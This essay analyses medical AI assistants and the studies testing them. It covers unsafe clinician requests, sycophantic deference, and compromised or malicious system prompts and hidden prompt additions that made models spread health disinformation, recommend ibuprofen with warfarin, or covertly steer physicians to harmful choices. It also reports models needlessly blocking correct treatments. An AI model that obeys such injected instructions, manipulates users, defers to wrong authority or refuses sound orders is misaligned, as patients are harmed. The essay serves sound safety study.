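A hospital's safeguards can fail even when no one is attacking them. A doctor in a hurry may ask a vague question, leave out a test result or give a wrong order. Her request looks like any legitimate one, so a filter that searches for attacks won't flag it.

### Four ambiguities in one question

Suppose someone who says she is a doctor asks the hospital's medication assistant whether her patient should temporarily stop taking metformin before a contrast scan the next morning. One of the assistant's four rules is never to change a dose.

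Metformin is a common diabetes drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The contrast dye for a CT scan can impair some patients' kidneys, and metformin may then build up and contribute to a rare but dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Patients with healthy kidneys can usually keep taking it. Patients with poor kidney function usually stop it around the time of the scan and restart after a blood test, although guidelines differ on the level of kidney function at which to stop.

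The assistant runs in the patient portal, so the login probably belongs to the patient, but the assistant can't tell who is typing. It could be a doctor at the bedside, a relative who is a doctor, or the patient herself, hoping for a fuller answer. The difference matters even if everyone means well, because a doctor will weigh the reply against what she knows and can order a blood test, while a patient may just stop taking her tablets. A reply that draws on the patient's kidney results also discloses something about those results, and the assistant may reveal records only to people the portal has authenticated.

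It is also unclear whether the rule covers the question. Skipping several tablets changes what the patient takes, so a strict reader would call it a dose change. But the doctor asked for information, and the hospital's leaflet on contrast scans may give patients the same advice. Whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of patients who want more of a drug and never considered a two-day pause.

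Even when the rule clearly applies, following it may leave the patient worse off. If her kidneys are failing and nobody else answers the question that evening, she may take her metformin with breakfast and go to the scan. The hospital might still want the assistant to follow the rule, because a model that breaks rules whenever it thinks a patient is in danger will sometimes be wrong.

Finally, the doctor has left out most of the facts that the answer depends on. She hasn't given the patient's kidney function or said whether the patient is acutely ill. She also hasn't said that the scan is a CT, and MRI contrast doesn't usually raise the same concern about metformin. Even a perfect ranking of its instructions wouldn't give a model these facts.

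Each ambiguity needs its own remedy. A login system can identify who is asking, and clearer wording can establish what a rule covers. The hospital has to decide in advance when safety overrides a rule. When facts are missing, the assistant has to ask for them or look them up.

### What answering, refusing and asking cost

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the choice between these replies is difficult. Suppose the assistant receives 100 such questions, and ten of the patients should stop metformin. Wrongly continuing the drug causes 50 points of harm, and stopping it needlessly causes 2, from a few days of higher blood sugar. Asking for the kidney result causes 1, from the delay. Refusing causes 3 because the doctor has to look elsewhere, and in two of the ten at-risk cases she doesn't, so the patient stays on metformin.

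| Reply to every question | Harm | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carry on" | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 | 500 |
| "Stop" | 90 × 2 = 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Refuse | 2 × 50 = 100 | 100 × 3 = 300 | 400 |
| Ask, then answer correctly | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 |

More generally, let *p* be the share of patients who should stop, *M* the harm of carrying on wrongly, *N* the harm of stopping needlessly and *c* the cost of asking. Asking beats giving everyone the same answer when:

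**c < the smaller of pM and (1 − p)N**

Here *pM* is 5 and *(1 − p)N* is 1.8, so asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each question is less than 1.8 points. In an emergency department the delay might push the penalty above that, and "stop" would then be the better default. If the assistant can fetch the kidney result with a tool call, asking places almost no burden on the doctor.

The calculation assumes that the model asks for the right fact, that the doctor knows it and that the final answer is correct. If the model often gave wrong answers, refusal would be a better option than the calculation implies. A sensible reply to the metformin question would give the hospital's published criteria, ask for the kidney result and the type of scan, and leave the order to the doctor. This respects the rule on most readings, because no dose changes until the doctor decides.

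### Unsafe orders

Some requests are clear but unsafe. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) measured how often models comply with them. The study appeared as a preprint in March and in *Communications Medicine* in September.

The team tested 20 models on 601 cases. Of these, 501 were variants of 50 invented hospital scenarios, and 100 came from real discharge recommendations in MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records. Every case included a request for something potentially unsafe, such as treating a patient without consent, prescribing opioids without an assessment or overriding a do-not-resuscitate order. In one discharge case, the chart recommended repeat blood tests within a week, and the model was asked not to arrange them, to reduce workload. The model then chose one of four actions, two unsafe and two safe.

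In the neutral condition, the prompt cast the model as a staff member completing a routine task. Six other conditions added pressure based on Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments: an order from a superior, an assurance that someone else was responsible, urgency, a threat of consequences for refusing, a claim that others had already complied, and a description of the task as an impersonal process. Some runs also included a short reminder to verify or escalate if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

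The total of more than ten million outputs comes from running many versions of each case several times. The researchers phrased each of the seven conditions in three ways and, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, also used three wordings of the reminder. Combined with four reminder settings (none, or one of the three wordings), this makes 84 versions of each case. Running each version ten times on each of 20 models gives 10,096,800 outputs, which matches the total in the preprint.

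| Share of harmful choices | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral condition | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| Order from a superior | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Invented scenarios, all conditions | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Discharge cases, all conditions | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All outputs | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The neutral row is the most important one for a hospital. With no added pressure, models still accepted the unsafe request about one time in seven. An order from a superior, the most effective form of pressure, raised harmful choices by only 1.7 percentage points without the reminder. The reminder had a larger effect than any of the pressures, but about one output in ten was still harmful.

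*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* misreports this baseline, citing the study as evidence that social pressure raised harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. Both figures come from prompts with an order from a superior, one with the reminder and one without, so the difference between them is the effect of the reminder. The confusion may come from the abstract of the preprint's earlier version, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, which gives the ranges for all conditions in brackets after a phrase about the neutral prompts.

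The preprint's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. The overall rates of 16.6% and 10.1% are higher than the rate for any single condition, which is impossible if they average those conditions. The neutral rates without the reminder are 8.8% for the invented scenarios and 44.4% for the discharge cases. Weighted by the number of cases, these give a neutral baseline of 14.7%, not 14.3%. The same calculation for an order from a superior gives 16.8%. With either set of figures, the pressure adds about two percentage points.

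Accounts of the two versions also describe the models differently. The preprint lists proprietary, open-source and medically tuned models, and according to its methods section, the team accessed the proprietary ones through their companies' interfaces. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, which covers the journal version, describes the models as open-weight. If that is right, the results have less bearing on the closed commercial models that many hospitals buy.

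Market Business News also reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. In 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, the model's answers all fell into the same category. In the rest they varied, sometimes between safe and harmful, so a single refusal of a dangerous request is weak evidence to a hospital that the model will refuse it again. The journal article describes the work as a proof of concept and doesn't estimate the risk in deployed systems.

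Models did much worse on the discharge cases. Omar and colleagues suggest that unsafe instructions look legitimate when they appear in routine clinical phrasing. But the kind of request may matter just as much. Cancelling a follow-up blood test is less drastic than overriding a do-not-resuscitate order, and doctors sometimes cancel tests for good reasons. A model that accepts the cancellation may be treating it as the newer plan, which it would be in most charts.

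### Requests with a false premise

A request can also rest on a mistake that the model knows enough to catch. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so it makes no sense to tell people to avoid one and take the other. *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on requests with this mistake for 50 drugs. Each request claimed that a drug had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take the same drug under its other name. A doctor would make the same mistake if she asked the medication assistant to switch patients from Glucophage to metformin, which is the drug in Glucophage.

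The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still wrote the misleading note every time. Llama 3 8B wrote it 94% of the time, and another Llama model had the lowest rate, 42%, according to *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work.

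Chen and colleagues then tried two hints, telling the model that it could reject a logically flawed request and that it should recall the drug's names before starting. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected the request and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. The hospital group's summary attributes this figure to the GPT models in general, but GPT-4o mini reached only 68%. Llama 3 8B began refusing in 66% of cases without identifying the flaw, which would leave a doctor unaware of her mistake.

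The researchers also trained two of the smaller models on 600 examples of correct rejections. On cancer drugs not in those examples, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 9% to 100%. The preprint reports that both trained models still complied with all 20 legitimate requests in a test set. A blog post, *three frontier models were asked*, instead reports that they complied with 15 and 12 of the 20. If those figures are right, the trained models refused far too many legitimate requests. These are 2024 models, and current ones may catch more of these errors unprompted.

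### Seniority, prestige and reasons

A doctor's job title has some influence on whether a model defers to her when they disagree, though it shouldn't settle the matter. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 multiple-choice clinical questions, each with a clinician's answer. They changed only the description of the clinician, keeping the case and the answer the same. The table shows how often each model switched to the clinician's answer when its initial answer was different.

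| Model | Student | Resident | Attending physician | Specialist in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

The effect isn't always harmful, because specialists are often right. Correct answers from a specialist raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. Correct answers from a medical student lowered it by 3.2 points, or about ten questions out of 308, so the model may have given the answers less weight because of who gave them. A student who notices that a patient's kidneys are failing might therefore have less influence on the medication assistant than a consultant who misses it.

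Workplace and country had smaller effects. GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in 6.6% of cases when the physician worked at a prestigious academic centre, compared with 2.8% when the physician worked at a rural hospital. The rate was 6.4% for physicians from the United States and 4.3% for those from Cameroon. Claimed past performance mattered more. GPT-4o's rate rose to 18.8% when the prompt included a claim that the physician had been right and the model wrong in all nine previous cases, although GPT-4o had seen none of those cases.

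Explanations were far more persuasive than professional authority. In a separate test, GPT-4o first answered alone, and a physician then disagreed. The physician's bare assertion of a wrong answer overturned 1.2% of GPT-4o's correct answers, and adding professional authority raised this to 3.8%. A plausible but fabricated explanation overturned 31.2%, and an explanation with authority overturned 38.7%. GPT-4o had written the fabricated explanations itself, which may have made them unusually convincing to it, and they were probably more polished than a tired doctor's mistaken note would be.

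A model that ignored explanations would be no safer. Genuine explanations corrected 93.5% of GPT-4o's initial errors, while the right answer alone corrected 19.6%. In one set of tests, Zhu and colleagues also found that the model was almost as confident after changing its answer for the worse as after a correct decision, so a doctor can't rely on its stated confidence to tell the two apart.

The number of colleagues also mattered. GPT-4o changed 22.0% of its correct answers when three physicians agreed on a wrong one, and 1.4% when one physician gave a wrong answer. When the prompt also claimed that the current guideline supported the model's original answer, the rate for three physicians fell to 0.7%. The model could not check that claim either. A hospital could use this effect by quoting its real guidelines in the system prompt, but quoting a false guideline would have the same effect.

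The influence of seniority varies widely between tests. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, presenting a wrong diagnosis as a specialist's opinion cut the pooled accuracy of five models to 35.5%. But Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed fewer answers when a senior physician repeated the same objection for ten rounds (8.3%) than when someone simply repeated that they disagreed (22.7%).

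The style of a document may matter more than its author's rank. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* appears to cover the same experiment that Science-Based Medicine described, in which a senior doctor's endorsement barely raised acceptance of false claims. Models accepted almost 47% of false claims in realistic hospital notes but only 9% of those in Reddit posts. Clinicians normally write in the style of hospital notes, so their mistakes also appear in the style that models accepted more often.

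### When the model repeats the doctor's reasoning

Doctors may give a model a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, then ask for a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that second opinion is independent, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first worked on the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

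Expert reasoning raised the share of replies that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from copying the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. Misleading reasoning, which left the correct diagnosis out, lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro.

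The misleading plans also contained harmful next steps, which physicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could cause death in at least one of 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. These figures overstate the risk of a single reply. Across all configurations, models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. When a model recommends a doctor's own mistake back to her, she may take it as confirmation.

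Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the model about its diagnosis. The table shows how often the model corrected a wrong diagnosis after a good argument, and how often it abandoned a right one after an argument for a plausible alternative.

| Model | Wrong diagnosis corrected | Right diagnosis abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
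| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost everyone, so its agreement was almost uninformative. More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. If a hospital chose a model only for its resistance to pressure, including pressure from patients, it could end up with one that ignores a doctor who has noticed its mistake. GPT-5 without reasoning looks like a compromise in this table, but it still abandoned nearly half of its correct diagnoses.

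Clinicians' explanations had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when she didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude model examines reasons critically but treats a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, although their experiment can't confirm this.

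When the researchers added a sentence in which the clinician said she wasn't confident in her reasoning, the three models in that test recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading input had made them miss, and they still benefited from expert input. But the sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. A doctor who thinks metformin is probably fine but hasn't seen the kidney result would do well to tell the assistant both things.

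### A model that can block orders

In the tests described so far, the clinician makes the final decision. *ClinAuth*, a benchmark set in a simulated hospital, gives the model more power. An attending physician proposes a treatment, and the model evaluates it and controls access to the electronic health record. The simulations vary the physician's tone, system-level incentives and oversight arrangements.

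Across 20,000 simulations, models refused 17.08% of correct treatments and allowed 37.33% of fatal errors. Overall, 27.17% of interactions with the record were harmful, which implies that about half of the test cases contained an error.

Real orders are rarely fatal mistakes, so at the same rates, most of the model's refusals on a ward would be wrong. Suppose one order in 100 is a fatal error, an invented and very high figure. Out of 10,000 orders, the model would stop about 63 of the 100 errors and let 37 through. It would also block about 1,691 of the 9,900 correct orders, so fewer than 4% of its refusals would be justified. Doctors who saw that many false alarms would soon learn to override the model, even when it was right.

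The 37.33% is hard to interpret because the incentives varied. If the prompt penalised a model for conflict with the physician, letting an error through might reflect obedience to the deployer rather than deference to the doctor.

### Wording and missing history

A model's answer to a doctor's question can depend on how the doctor words it. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with synonyms and rearranged sentences in questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical examination questions. The models generally handled simple synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the context was misleading. In one illustration, a model identified chronic lung disease in the original text but fluid on the lungs after the sentences changed order.

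Another of Alkaeed's illustrations is closer to a hierarchy failure. After a change of vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis but no longer used the output format the prompt required. A new word can apparently make a model less likely to follow an instruction without affecting its medical answer.

This is weak evidence about current systems. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several from the older BERT family, which were not built to follow instructions in conversation. Some of the replacements may also have changed the meaning. One of the paper's example synonym swaps replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

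Missing facts are a more serious problem than odd wording. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied missing facts by writing four cases as messages from patients. Each case begins with a vague complaint, and the danger becomes clear only later. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but it later emerges that she has diabetes and has skipped her insulin. They ran each case on three models, with and without a system prompt that told the model to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

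| First reply | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The models asked questions first in every case, as instructed, but two of the three still didn't ask the one that would have revealed the diabetes. Getting a model to ask questions with a rule is easier than getting it to ask the right ones. If the hospital knows which fact matters, its system prompt should name it. For metformin, the prompt should tell the assistant to get a recent kidney result before discussing a contrast scan.

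Chest pain was the exception, with all three models opening with emergency warnings and asking questions without any instruction, probably because the complaint sounds alarming. The other cases began with something that sounded harmless. A doctor's question about metformin also sounds routine, so a model may be less likely to look for missing information. The study had only four cases and one run per model in each condition, so it shows that models can fail to ask for missing information, but not how often they do.

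### Which tests involved a rule

Very little of this evidence concerns specific hospital rules. Most of the tests gave the model a role or a general aim and then measured its judgement.

| Test | Instruction to the model | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe orders, no reminder | Act as a member of hospital staff | Poor judgement |
| Unsafe orders, with reminder | Verify or escalate if a choice conflicts with policy or safety | A broken general rule, or a conflict that the model didn't notice |
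| Illogical drug requests | None in the basic version | Poor judgement |
| Seniority and prestige | Diagnose correctly from the evidence | Poor judgement |
| Clinician's reasoning | Carry out an independent analysis | Poor judgement, and perhaps a broken instruction |
| Blocking orders | Incentives that varied between simulations | Poor judgement, or obedience to the incentives |
| Changes of wording | Answer an examination question in a set format | Poor judgement, or a broken formatting rule |
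| Missing history, with instruction | Ask before advising | A broken rule, though no request opposed it |

The reminder in Omar and colleagues' study comes closest to a deployer's rule that conflicts with a clinician's request. But the model has to decide whether a conflict exists, and the preprint doesn't establish that the reminder outranked the request. A rule such as "never change a dose" leaves less to the model's judgement in one respect but more in another, because the model has to decide what counts as a change, as the metformin question shows.

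A hospital could fill this gap for its own assistant by testing it on eight versions of the metformin question. The versions would vary in whether the rule is present, whether the kidney result is included, and whether the doctor's role comes from the login system or only from her own message. Comparing versions with and without the rule would show its effect, and doing the same for the kidney result would show whether the assistant detects that the result is missing. The replies should differ across versions: the hospital might want a full answer for a verified doctor who supplies the result, a question about the result for a verified doctor who doesn't, and the standard leaflet for anyone whose role the assistant can't confirm.

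## When the top-level instruction is harmful

If a medication assistant's top-level instruction prevents it from warning a patient on warfarin about ibuprofen, a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will withhold the warning every time. The hierarchy determines which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, but not whether that instruction is safe. Anyone who writes or alters the system prompt therefore gains the deployer's authority over every conversation that follows.

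An attacker who edits the system prompt can affect every patient who signs in, while a patient who talks the assistant into a double dose mainly endangers herself. Patients can't see the attacker's instruction, so they have no reason to question it.

### How a harmful rule reaches the system prompt

A *malicious deployer* configures a model to do harm from the start. For example, someone who sells a useless cancer diet could set up a chatbot that recommends it over chemotherapy. They would not need to hack anything or hold a medical licence, because whoever writes the system prompt has deployer authority.

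In a *compromised configuration*, an outsider changes an honest hospital's system prompt. The outsider might steal an administrator's password or break into the software that assembles the model's input. Lee and colleagues warn about compromised plug-ins and middleware, the software that connects other programs, because the user gets no sign of the tampering. Mindgard did something similar within its own session by getting Doctronic's public chatbot to accept changes to its instructions. Staff who test a tampered assistant may also notice nothing, since it can behave normally in conversations the change doesn't affect.

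An *honest deployer's badly written rule* can cause harm without an attacker, as in the ibuprofen example. A sound rule can also become dangerous when it is out of date, for instance if the hospital changes its triage number and the assistant keeps sending emergencies to the old one. A manager trying to reduce workload could in good faith write a standing rule against follow-up blood tests, much like the single request that Omar and colleagues tested, and the assistant would apply it to patients who need the tests.

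Even careful guidance can affect models in opposite ways. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes how the researcher Isaac Kohane guided models with sample clinical decisions. GPT-4 became more consistent and closer to his decisions, while Claude moved further from both his decisions and its own earlier answers.

In every case, the model receives an instruction in the deployer's position. It cannot check who wrote the instruction or why, so it can judge only the content.

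### Health-disinformation chatbots

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious deployer, giving five models system instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

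GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 (40%). Even if those 20 answers were independent, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%. In an exploratory test, the researchers also got a customised version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT Store to produce similar disinformation.

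These results are compatible with the evidence that older models follow system prompts badly. Llama 3.1 70B rarely obeyed the system prompt in *Control Illusion*, where user instructions conflicted with it. A closely related model obeyed the malicious instructions every time, but nobody opposed them. A weak hierarchy lets a patient argue her way past a good rule, but it does little to protect patients who ask honest questions without challenging a harmful instruction.

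All the disinformation was unsafe output. It was also a hierarchy failure if the model's developer forbids health disinformation, because the developer outranks the deployer. Modi and colleagues scored the answers but did not test a stated developer rule, so their study can't show why Claude's other 12 answers were not disinformation. The most likely reason is the safety training Claude received from its developer.

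The models date from 2024, and the closest later studies tested a different route, in which users request the disinformation. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* compared six public chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that two DeepSeek models produced nearly all the disinformation that testers requested. A GPT-4o reasoning model, accessed through Copilot, produced it in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds of prompting. Many Chinese hospitals already use DeepSeek in clinical work.

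Neither study shows how current models would respond to Modi and colleagues' system instructions. Public chatbots come with their company's own instructions and content filters. A malicious deployer who connects directly to the underlying model writes the system prompt and may face fewer filters, so ChatGPT's good result doesn't necessarily apply in that setting.

### Harmful additions to a medical prompt

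An attacker who wants to avoid notice could leave the assistant's role unchanged and add a sentence. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such additions in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. In their scenario, a third-party application adds hidden instructions to each user's question before passing it to the model.

The researchers gave models summaries of 200 hospital discharge notes and set three tasks: advising on COVID-19 vaccination, suggesting a diagnosis and a drug, and listing the tests the patient needed. The malicious additions to the prompt told the models to argue against the vaccine, to give every patient ibuprofen and warfarin together, or to order a series of scans. The table shows how often five of the eight models made each recommendation, first with the normal prompt and then with the addition.

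| Model | Vaccine | Ibuprofen with warfarin | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% → 6.5% | 1.0% → 61.2% | 29.9% → 93.5% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4.0% | 0.5% → 80.6% | 24.9% → 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 86.0% | 36.0% → 95.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.0% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 82.6% | 33.8% → 92.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% → 11.9% | 2.5% → 11.4% | 6.5% → 16.9% |

PMC-Llama, a medically tuned model, changed its drug and scan recommendations least. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty interpreting instructions, so it would probably also struggle to follow a hospital's good rules. They also conclude that newer models are no more robust than older ones. That holds for the scans, but GPT-4o added the dangerous drug pair less often than GPT-4 did.

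The additions were less effective at getting GPT-4 to advise against vaccination for a second set of patients, taken from published case reports. Many of those reports described completed treatment and its outcome, and the researchers suggest that this left less reason to predict complications from a vaccine.

Plausible justifications also make the manipulation hard to detect. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling normal responses from malicious ones. Guessing between two equally common labels would score about 50%, so GPT-4 may have labeled almost every response normal, and the researchers may have scored only the malicious ones.

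The study may not have tested deployer authority. The paper describes the malicious text as an addition to the system prompt, but its methods section uses that term only for a general description of the model's role. The researchers attached the malicious text to the task instructions that followed, so it may have had only a user's rank. This probably mattered little, because no other instruction opposed it. In the other half of the study, training models on poisoned examples caused similar shifts and had little effect on their scores in general medical tests.

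### Advertising beside the patient's case

A deployer can also influence a model without giving it an instruction. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai study in which researchers placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement right before a clinical case. Across 12 models and 33 cases, the share of responses choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%.

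The effect varied by developer. According to Inc. Russia, the increase reported in the preprint was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's. In four combinations of model and case, adding the advertisement raised the rate at which the model chose the drug from 0% to 100%.

The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations between clinically appropriate treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, so a check for unsafe advice would find nothing wrong. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the free-text responses the researchers examined, so a patient reading the answer would usually see no sign of it either.

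### Physicians working with a steered model

Hospitals often rely on a clinician's approval to catch bad output. In a 2026 preprint, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested whether physicians notice when a model is working against them.

The experiment involved 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, which covers life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases with an AI assistant. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. The *aligned* instructions told the model to steer the physician towards correct options, and the *adversarial* instructions towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

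| Outcome | Aligned | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices at targeted decision points | 2% | 49% |
| Correct choices at targeted decision points | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful choice | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful choices was 47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 51. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful choice with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

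Because every physician used both versions, differences in skill between two groups can't explain the result. Greater clinical experience gave no clear protection, but some physicians do seem to have resisted better than others. The 2,485 targeted decision points average about 11 per physician, or five or six under each set of instructions if evenly divided. If every physician had the same independent 49% chance of a harmful choice each time, only about six of the 225 would have avoided harmful choices altogether, but 35 did.

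The comparison probably overstates the harm relative to having no AI. The 2% rate comes from physicians whose assistant was steering them towards correct answers, and unaided physicians would probably have made more harmful choices. An older experiment, described in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), also tested clinicians without AI. About 450 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 61.7% with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explaining the model's predictions recovered only about two percentage points of that loss, even when the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant information.

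The physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study were also working on simulated cases, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague at the bedside. Hudes adds in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The 49% rate shows what could happen if someone instructed an assistant to mislead its users. Few ordinary clinical assistants have such instructions, so the rate doesn't estimate how often they cause harm.

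Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and decision-making authority alone can't make conversational AI safe. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, goes further and calls for strict technical limits on what models may output. The experiment supports the first conclusion within its setting but didn't test such limits.

Training clinicians to use AI may not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* covers a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who could consult error-free advice. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

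How well human review works depends partly on when the physician sees the model's output. A physician who reasons through a case with the assistant and then approves the result isn't an independent check, because the assistant has already shaped her view. The physicians in Utah's pilot review a recommendation the AI has already made. They may be harder to mislead than physicians in a long conversation, but Barrit and colleagues did not test that arrangement. A hospital could also have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the model's.

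Patients would probably struggle to notice when a model is following a harmful instruction. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication, with an AI advisor. Advisors with a hidden aim raised the odds that participants preferred an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called those advisors helpful, depending on the advisor and the type of decision.

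### What stricter obedience costs

A developer that trains a model to obey deployers more strictly protects sound rules from users who push against them. The same training may make the model follow harmful rules more reliably. Let *a* be the chance that the model keeps a sound rule when a patient opposes it, and *b* the chance that it follows a harmful one. If *u* conversations contain a patient opposing a sound rule, *q* conversations take place under a harmful one, and each failure causes harm *U* or *H* respectively, the total harm is:

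**u(1 − a)U + qbH**

Suppose a model has 10,000 conversations across all of a developer's customers. In 500 of them, a patient pushes against a sound rule, and the model causes 1 point of harm each time it gives in. Another 50 take place under a harmful rule, and the model causes 20 points of harm each time it obeys. These numbers are invented.

| Model | *a* | *b* | Harm from broken rules | Harm from harmful rules | Total |
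|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely obedient | 80% | 90% | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Strictly obedient | 98% | 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Strictly obedient, with safety limits | 98% | 20% | 10 | 200 | 210 |

In this example, stricter obedience alone has a net benefit only if fewer than 45 of the 10,000 conversations take place under a harmful rule. A hospital that trusts its own system prompt may reasonably expect to be well below that figure and prefer the strict model. But the developer has to train the model for every deployer, including the seller of cancer diets.

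Safety limits change the result because they reduce *b* without reducing *a*. They must outrank the deployer's instructions, as OpenAI's Root and System rules do, or a malicious deployer could switch them off. But they can also make the model reject sound rules. If that happened in 1% of the other 9,950 conversations, at 1 point each, the total would rise to about 310.

Making the model less obedient would be a poor substitute for these limits. Modi and colleagues' results suggest that *b* can be close to 100% even in models with a weak hierarchy, as long as nobody opposes the harmful instruction. A less obedient model mainly helps patients who become suspicious and press for a straight answer, which most patients would have no reason to do.

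### How much authority a medical deployer should have

One argument for broad authority is that hospitals have information that a model lacks. A palliative care team may use opioid doses that would be dangerous for most patients. A nursing school might want a chatbot to play a parent who believes vaccine myths, so students can practise responding. The chatbot's system prompt could look much like the ones Modi and colleagues wrote. A rigid limit would block both uses.

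Cautious rules also work only if the model obeys them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), researchers told the diagnostic system AMIE to interview simulated patients but leave all individual medical advice to a supervising physician. AMIE followed this restriction accurately, and the supervising physicians strongly preferred its consultations to those of clinicians working under the same restriction. A hospital couldn't rely on this arrangement if the model could break the rule whenever it judged that doing so would help a patient. Patients could also invent emergencies to get around the rule.

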